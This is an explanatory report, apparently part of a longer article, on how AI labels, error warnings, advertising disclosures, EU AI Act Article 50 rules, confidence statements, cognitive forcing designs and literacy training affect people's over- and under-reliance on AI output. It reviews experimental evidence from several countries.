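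Real photos with false captions probably gained credibility because people assumed that the platform had labelled every suspicious post. This could do harm, since misleading posts often use genuine photos out of context. However, Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of AI labels on news headlines found no such effect on unlabelled headlines, so the effect may be specific to images. The damage to true claims may also be rarer outside the experiment. The researchers couldn't find enough true posts with realistic AI images and had to make some by rewriting the captions of false ones, and most news agencies don't yet illustrate their stories with such images.

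Participants also seemed to overestimate their ability to spot AI images. In the group where every AI image had a label, 67% had the impression that some AI images lacked one. The question may have suggested this to them, but someone this confident could easily mistake a real photo for an AI image that the platform had failed to label.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Experts searched posts on sensitive subjects for deepfakes, which are realistic but deceptive images and videos. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts found, though the people who posted them may have labelled some of the rest.

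Patchy labelling could do more harm than good. Suppose platforms label a share *q* of all fakes. A label lowers belief in a fake by *x* percentage points, but the presence of labels elsewhere raises belief in each unlabelled fake by *y* points. If all fakes get equal attention, labels reduce belief in fakes overall only when

*q* × *x* > (1 − *q*) × *y*

With *q* at 33%, a label would have to lower belief about twice as much as its absence raises it. Nobody knows whether real labels have that large an effect, because people scrolling through a feed spend only seconds on each post and may not notice the labels.

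Another option is to label posts that could mislead people, however they were made. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research in which both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts. An AI label alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with those posts, and labels that warned of harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. But someone has to decide which posts are misleading, which is much harder than detecting AI and more likely to provoke accusations of bias.

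### Warnings that AI can be wrong

Most Americans already know that AI makes mistakes. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words whether they check its output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they did at least sometimes.

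Their explanations suggest how overconfidence can make a warning less effective. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Such a user can agree that "AI can make mistakes" and still miss the mistakes that look plausible. One respondent trusted AI because "it has access to the entire internet". Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers may take a warning about mistakes to mean that it could find an outdated web page, rather than that it could invent a fact.

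Kelley and colleagues also had people highlight the words they liked or disliked in sample notices. About four people liked "Verify the results" for every one who disliked it, compared with about 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". Some respondents wanted to know how to check, and one said that having to check seems to defeat the purpose of using AI. These results show which notices people like, but they don't show which ones work. Three of the researchers work at Google, which has an interest in notices that don't put customers off.

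Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other. Half of the students saw a prominent warning with the feedback. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

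This trial is weaker evidence against warnings than its title suggests. Few students followed the advice in the first place, so there was little over-reliance for a warning to reduce. The researchers had also deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily accepting a wrong answer. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval compatible with a warning lowering the rate of switching from 15% to about 8% or raising it to about 32%.

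A US experiment had a more encouraging result. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 online workers answered two difficult questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers made sure that about half of the advice on the law school questions was wrong. For a quarter of the participants, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

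On the law-school questions, participants who disagreed with the advice at first behaved as follows.

| | No reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopted right advice** | 66% | 71% |
| **Adopted wrong advice** | 56% | 44% |
| **Ratio of the two** | 1.17 | 1.62 |

The reminder appeared to reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. It was also the only design tested in which people's confidence rose less after they followed wrong advice than after they followed right advice. But it didn't significantly improve their final scores, and it had no clear effect on how well they used advice about the jars. The researchers compared this ratio with the control group's twelve times, across three designs and several ways of measuring reliance, so one result at the 4% significance level may be luck. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and a daily user might stop noticing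 it, just as developers tired of their agent's permission requests.

The same reminder appeared under right and wrong advice, so people can't have used it to tell which advice to reject. If the effect was real, they must have thought harder about the advice and recognised some of the mistakes themselves. They could do this because anyone can reason through a logic question. The man with the sore back can't work out by reasoning alone whether ibuprofen interacts with his blood-pressure tablets, so a reminder will help him only if it prompts him to check a leaflet or ask a pharmacist.

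*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed this research and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches studied. The review separates three things a notice might change: whether people suspect an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Most studies measured only the last. In one study, the interventions made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of the false information it gave them. More specific notices looked more effective. When researchers described where an AI system tends to fail, people caught more of its errors in three different fields.

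A company might still want a general warning to protect itself from lawsuits, but Blanchard and colleagues think such a warning offers limited protection. They cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, although correct information was available elsewhere on the airline's website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible.

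### Answers that advertisers influence

An advertising notice concerns a motive, so it can matter even when everything in an answer is true. If the man with the sore back asks for a painkiller and the chatbot recommends an expensive brand, the advice may be medically sound. But he won't learn from a "sponsored" label what he needs to know, which is that a cheaper tablet with the same ingredient would work as well and that the advertiser may be the reason the chatbot didn't mention it.

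In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), 46% of people across 32 countries said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers. A majority said so in 15 countries. But 54% of Indians said they would trust it more, compared with 6% of Canadians.

Several things other than a failure to understand conflicts of interest could explain the Indian result. The habit of agreeing with survey questions may have contributed, though the 48-point gap between India and Canada is more than twice the largest effect this habit could have had on Ipsos's questions about excitement and nervousness. Respondents may also have taken "influenced by advertisers" to suggest that a tool has accurate prices and product details, or that well-known companies are willing to be associated with it. The affluent Indians whom Ipsos surveys may use chatbots for shopping and find information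 from brands useful. People who think they can easily recognise a sales pitch would also see little harm in one, though this would explain indifference better than extra trust.

Ipsos could test these explanations by asking people to explain in their own words what an advertiser's influence would mean. If most Indians described better product information, their answer would be reasonable, though they would still be exposed to a chatbot that favours whoever pays. If they described paid recommendations and trusted the tool more anyway, there would be much stronger reason for concern about overconfidence.

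Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* reports an Ipsos poll of 1,085 US adults, in which 63% agreed that ads in AI search results would reduce their trust in those results. An ad next to an answer is easier to recognise and ignore than an advertiser's influence on the answer itself, so objecting to visible ads may not protect people from that influence.

These figures all describe attitudes, not behaviour. Testing behaviour would require showing people the same sponsored recommendation with and without a notice and recording what they choose.

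### Article 50 of the AI Act

The EU's main rules on AI notices are in Article 50 of the AI Act. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, though text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Separate duties cover systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data.

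The 2026 amendments left the substance of these duties unchanged, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cobalt, generative systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement, and companies don't have to mark older content. The European Commission adopted guidelines on 20 July 2026, and a voluntary code of practice offers practical help with marking AI content. Companies that don't follow the code must still meet the duties. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

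Judging by the experiments, these rules will do little to help people catch wrong answers. Article 50 is mostly about the origin of content, and people can't tell whether something is true just from knowing that AI made it. The man with the sore back gains nothing from a notice that he is talking to AI, because he opened the chatbot himself. The article doesn't require a warning that answers can be wrong. It also doesn't require a notice that an advertiser has shaped them, though other EU rules on advertising and consumer protection may apply in that case.

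The exemptions also leave some content unlabeled where a label might help. People who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes don't have to disclose them, and Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this exemption could cover a large share of social media users. The exemption for reviewed text rests on the assumption that reviewers catch mistakes, but readers can't see how carefully an editor read an article. If labels reduce trust in text, as they did in the British experiment, publishers have a reason to use this exemption whenever they can.

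Marks that software can read are more promising because they don't depend on what readers know. A platform can detect them and add a label, or a newspaper can check a photo before printing it. But when Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI content with standard marks to the four platforms, the platforms labelled only 61% of it and commonly removed the marks afterwards. The audit came out in September 2026, before the marking duty applied to older systems, so labelling may since have improved. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, lists prominent labels as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections or public health, but doesn't require platforms to use them.

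Article 50 is easier to defend as a matter of honesty. Many people want to know whether a person or a machine made what they are looking at, regardless of its accuracy, and 76% of the people who saw labels in the image experiment wanted them on real platforms. Lawmakers can reasonably require labels to meet that demand, but they shouldn't count on them to stop people from believing false claims.

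### Design rules that the evidence supports

The evidence favours notices that help people make a specific decision over notices that make them generally wary. It supports some rules much better than others.

| Design rule | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| **Describe where the system tends to fail** | People caught more errors in three fields |
| **Give a source that people can check** | People relied less on wrong answers |
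| **Ask people to verify, and explain how** | A reminder improved reliance on one of two tasks, and Americans preferred this wording |
| **Label misleading content separately from AI content** | Harm labels did more to reduce people's intention to share misinformation |
| **Explain that an AI label is not a verdict on truth** | Inferred from mistakes in the image experiment |
| **Show which recommendation an advertiser paid for** | Inferred from surveys of attitudes |

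The rule about sources comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment with 308 people. Unlike sources, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A notice that adds a paragraph of reasoning could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing, while a link to the official ibuprofen leaflet lets the user check the answer.

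None of these rules has been clearly tested in an emerging economy. The reminder was tested in the United States, and the image labels were tested in the United States and the EU. The EU sample may have included people from emerging economies such as Poland, but too few to draw conclusions about them. Kıyak and colleagues work at a university in Türkiye, so their trial of the general warning may be an exception, but they found no effect.

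Companies that sell the same chatbot worldwide should test a disclosure notice in each country rather than simply translate it, because users may react to it differently. In Canada, a line disclosing an advertiser's influence would probably make some users more careful. If Indian users meant what they told Ipsos, the same line could make many of them more willing to follow the paid recommendation.

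## Designs and training meant to produce calibrated reliance

A remedy for over-reliance on AI must reduce it without causing an equal rise in under-reliance. Making people suspicious of everything an AI system produces is the simplest way to stop them from accepting its mistakes, but they would then reject many right answers too.

Suppose a company puts a banner above its chatbot urging users to doubt the answers. It tests the banner on 100 answers, 80 of them correct.

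| | Without the banner | With the banner |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers rejected (of 80)** | 8 (10%) | 20 (25%) |
| **Wrong answers accepted (of 20)** | 15 (75%) | 12 (60%) |
| **Total mistakes** | 23 | 32 |

The banner cut over-reliance by 15 percentage points, or a fifth, but under-reliance also rose by 15 points. Because most of the answers were right, users made more mistakes than before, even though the company could truthfully announce the drop in over-reliance.

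Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau got a similar result when they gave people AI advice on classifying images and let its quality decline during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318, the German research centre where the two work.

The opposite failure, in which people accept more of the AI's advice whether it is right or wrong, is easier to miss because it can raise accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw what it had concluded from the photos and from the specifications, with explanations. The fuller display raised people's accuracy from 62% to 67%. They followed right advice more often (77% of the time, up from 68%)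 but overrode wrong advice less often (35%, down from 44%). They had become more compliant without getting better at telling right advice from wrong, and they were still less accurate than if they had accepted every verdict, which would have given them 75%.

### Stating how sure the AI is

Users could choose which answers to check if they knew how likely each one was to be right. Language models contain some of this information, because they assign a probability to each answer they might give. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of it reaches users. In the experiments, 301 people in the United States read answers from three models and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

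The researchers then compared randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, while readers' estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time (chance would give 50%). The internal probabilities therefore held a good deal of information about errors that the models' text did not convey.

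Readers were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure". To simulate a chatbot that hedges at the right moments, the researchers kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. Readers' confidence then followed the model's accuracy more closely.

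However, their own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants agreed with the model in 82% of responses. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. They could now recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. The man with the sore back would be better off, because he could respond to "I am not sure" by calling a pharmacist.

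A hedge is useful only if it tends to appear on wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and marks 20 answers as doubtful. If 15 of the marked answers are wrong, a user who checks only those will find 15 of the 20 mistakes. If the marks have nothing to do with accuracy, she will find about four and miss about 16, which she may trust more than if the chatbot had marked nothing. Good calibration alone doesn't solve this, because the chatbot would be perfectly calibrated if it claimed to be 80% sure of every answer, but its users would have no idea which answers to check.

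In tests, how well models' confidence matches their accuracy has varied by model and task. Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while a version of GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on trivia. Koch describes research on fact-checking in several languages in which smaller models were less accurate but expressed more confidence, and larger ones hedged more appropriately. Other researchers found that leading models had trouble recognising when medical questions could not be answered. All these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be better at flagging their own errors.

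Asking a chatbot how sure it is may tell users less than its internal probabilities would, but ordinary users can't see those probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which stated confidence was less accurate than the internal probabilities.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations should help users spot bad reasoning, but most describe how the system reached its answer without adding evidence that the answer is right. In the car experiment, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70% to 75%, while the share of wrong advice they overrode stayed about the same (40% without explanations, 38% with them). The explanations made decisions slightly more accurate, but they did not produce calibrated reliance, because they reduced under-reliance without reducing over-reliance. Mishra and colleagues also found no sign that people had become better at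 telling good advice from bad. The explanations described the system's reasoning and did not give people the facts they needed about the car.

Showing the separate verdicts did more harm. When the verdicts from the photos and the specifications agreed, people who could see this overrode 25% of wrong advice, while those who couldn't overrode 37.5%. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change what people did. The AI was no more likely to be right when its verdicts agreed, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time in both cases. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice and treats a matching answer as confirmation runs a similar risk.

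A link to a source can provide evidence from outside the system, which may be why sources did better than explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The user still has to open the link and understand the source.

Professionals may need a different design from the public. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online. In three of the conditions with AI suggestions, the tutors were more likely than the online group to give a wrong answer when the AI was right. A design that makes people harder to persuade could help the online group but make the tutors less accurate.

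### Answering first and explaining back

Doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt snap judgements, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI. They showed 199 people in the United States photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the "cognitive forcing" designs, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

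| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose the AI's wrong ingredient** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Chose the right ingredient overall** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so participants must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases was about 67% with the forcing designs and 72% with the ordinary ones. That drop may be due to chance. If it is real, the value of forcing depends on how often the AI is wrong. With the same effects and an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points.

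The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a half-minute wait. For someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day, the waits would total ten minutes. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones, and people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong.

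The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much people enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people both high and low in this trait find the right ingredient. But on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, success rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effort and from 3% to 6% among the rest, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

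A more recent experiment found weaker effects. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people in Britain and the United States reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before their final review, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some about both and some about neither.

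People who considered the assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who considered what-if questions missed the most. The paper recommends questions about assumptions, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the ranking on accuracy reversed. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking its customers could easily pick the wrong one. People who used generative AI more were less likely to revise their first impression of a plan.

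Explaining an answer back, as Fernandes and colleagues proposed, has less direct support. The closest evidence is the school experiment Koch describes, in which one AI tutor made students reason for themselves. But that experiment compared students' marks, not how often they caught the tutor's mistakes. Explaining back might strengthen a false belief if the wrong answer is neat and easy to restate.

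### Feedback on one's own accuracy

People also need to know how good their own judgement is, because overruling an AI system helps only when they are more likely than the system to be right. A nurse, for example, may do well to overrule a chatbot about her own patients but not about tax.

Koch reports a study by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more sensibly and achieved better results with it. Feedback can improve this calibration, but only partly. In research by Li and colleagues, it weakened people's tendency to become as confident as the AI seemed to be, but did not eliminate it.

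Feedback had a large effect on reliance in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. But the feedback included the right answers, so people could judge both the assistant's accuracy and their own, and learning about either could have changed their behaviour.

Motivating people to be accurate is a poor substitute for giving them this information. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that usually got the chosen questions wrong. Paying participants for accuracy raised it from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people achieved without AI.

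Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the correct answer to every question people ask an AI system. A hospital could still tell doctors which of their disagreements with the system later proved justified, and a chatbot company could occasionally ask users practice questions with known answers. The practice questions would have to resemble the ones people normally ask, because a user who learns that she is good at catching errors in logic puzzles may wrongly conclude that she can catch them in medical advice.

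### What training changes

Training is at a disadvantage to the other remedies because it may come months before the user meets a wrong answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompting doctors at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about their biases did. Few trials of AI literacy training have measured reliance on both right and wrong output, and their results conflict.

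*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a small randomised trial with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. One group spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The other read only a brief introduction. Both groups then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

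| | Brief introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendations accepted** | 56% | 49% |
| **Right recommendations rejected** | 19% | 37% |

The fall in over-reliance could easily be due to chance, while the larger rise in under-reliance was statistically significant. Yet students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, even though their judgement had not improved. With only 36 students, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit.

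It also gives reason to doubt that slowing people down is enough. Students who took longer over recommendations rejected more of them, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

Puppart and Aru cite more encouraging results from two experiments with other AI systems. In one, a short text warned people that the system did worse on unfamiliar data, and over-reliance fell. In the other, a five-minute lesson reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Short texts may therefore work when they tell people where a particular system fails.

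Practice may work better than reading. In the two-hour French workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, pupils spent part of the time predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the chatbot's answer and trying again. Two days later, they tackled six science problems with suggested prompts, half of which left out important information. They accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% among pupils who hadn't attended. They accepted good prompts nearly as often as the other pupils (74% against 79%). When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems.

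These pupils seem to have become more selective, not just warier, although the drop for poor prompts was not significantly larger than the drop for good ones. The researchers also assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test.

Lessons on spotting AI-generated images have had the same problem as the red banner. Earlier training with portraits helped people catch fakes but made them reject more real photos. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a brief expert-taught course improved analysts' accuracy on real images, so this side effect is avoidable.

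Some evaluations rely on participants' ratings of themselves. In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), students' average confidence in detecting facts invented by AI rose from 2.9 to 4.1, the largest gain among the eight areas of confidence. If their ability to detect them rose less, the course left them more overconfident than before, and ratings alone can't rule this out. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. They reported higher AI literacy than a control group, but trust fell by about the same amount in both groups.

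*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that AI literacy recalibrates trust rather than raising it. It describes people with moderate literacy as the best calibrated and warns that the heaviest users may rely on AI too much. The Estonian trial doesn't fit this account, because its lesson's clearest effect was to make students reject more right answers.

Any benefit from training may also fade. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching students about AI by exposing them to its failures, and notes that similar training against misinformation weakens after about 13 days without a refresher. If AI lessons fade as quickly, a yearly course at work would do little for most of the year.

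### Studies in India and Pakistan

Most of these experiments recruited people in the United States or Europe, often through websites that pay research participants. The results may not hold where people use AI in other languages or have fewer ways to check its answers. A link to a drug leaflet helps only someone who can read it, and a hedged answer is less useful to someone who has nobody else to ask. People with cheap phones may also end up using smaller models, which were overconfident in the fact-checking research.

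*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) suggests that community health workers in India also over-rely on chatbots. Workers in the study accepted more than half of the incorrect answers, even in fairly clear-cut cases. They did better with a chatbot styled after a health department. They found its interface unfamiliar and paused to compare its advice with what they knew, although an official appearance might be expected to make people more deferential. The unfamiliar interface had much the same effect as a forcing design, but that effect may disappear once workers get used to it.

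*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors with error-free suggestions scored 85% on average, while those with deliberate errors in three of the six suggestions scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

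Twenty hours of training didn't make these doctors immune to bad advice. But every participant had received the training, so we can't tell from this trial whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The trial also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the difference may be the help that correct suggestions gave the doctors who received them.

### Checks by providers and institutions

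People who would rather not leave the checking to users can accept all these results and still object that the gains are too small. The researchers in Pakistan, for instance, want robust safeguards in place before hospitals widely adopt such systems.

A simple calculation shows how making a chatbot more accurate could prevent more mistakes than a forcing design. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and users accept 64% of the wrong ones, as participants did with the ordinary designs in the meal experiment. They would accept about 6.4 wrong answers. A forcing design that cuts acceptance to 48% would reduce this to 4.8. If the company instead halved the number of wrong answers, users would accept only 3.2, with no extra effort. Even if the chatbot's greater reliability led them to stop checking altogether, they would accept five, about as many as with forcing. The improvement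 would also help people who dislike mental effort.

Even a better chatbot can't take account of facts it doesn't have, such as the blood-pressure tablets that the man with the sore back forgot to mention. But the company could design it to ask about other medicines before it recommends a painkiller, so that he wouldn't have to recognise a bad recommendation himself.

Designs that leave the decision to users also depend on the company, which decides whether an answer's wording reflects the model's internal probabilities and whether sources appear. The company may have little commercial reason to add protections that slow people down, since users in both forcing experiments tended to prefer designs that protected them less. An employer or a regulator could still require these protections, but would first need evidence that they reduce over-reliance without making people reject more right answers.
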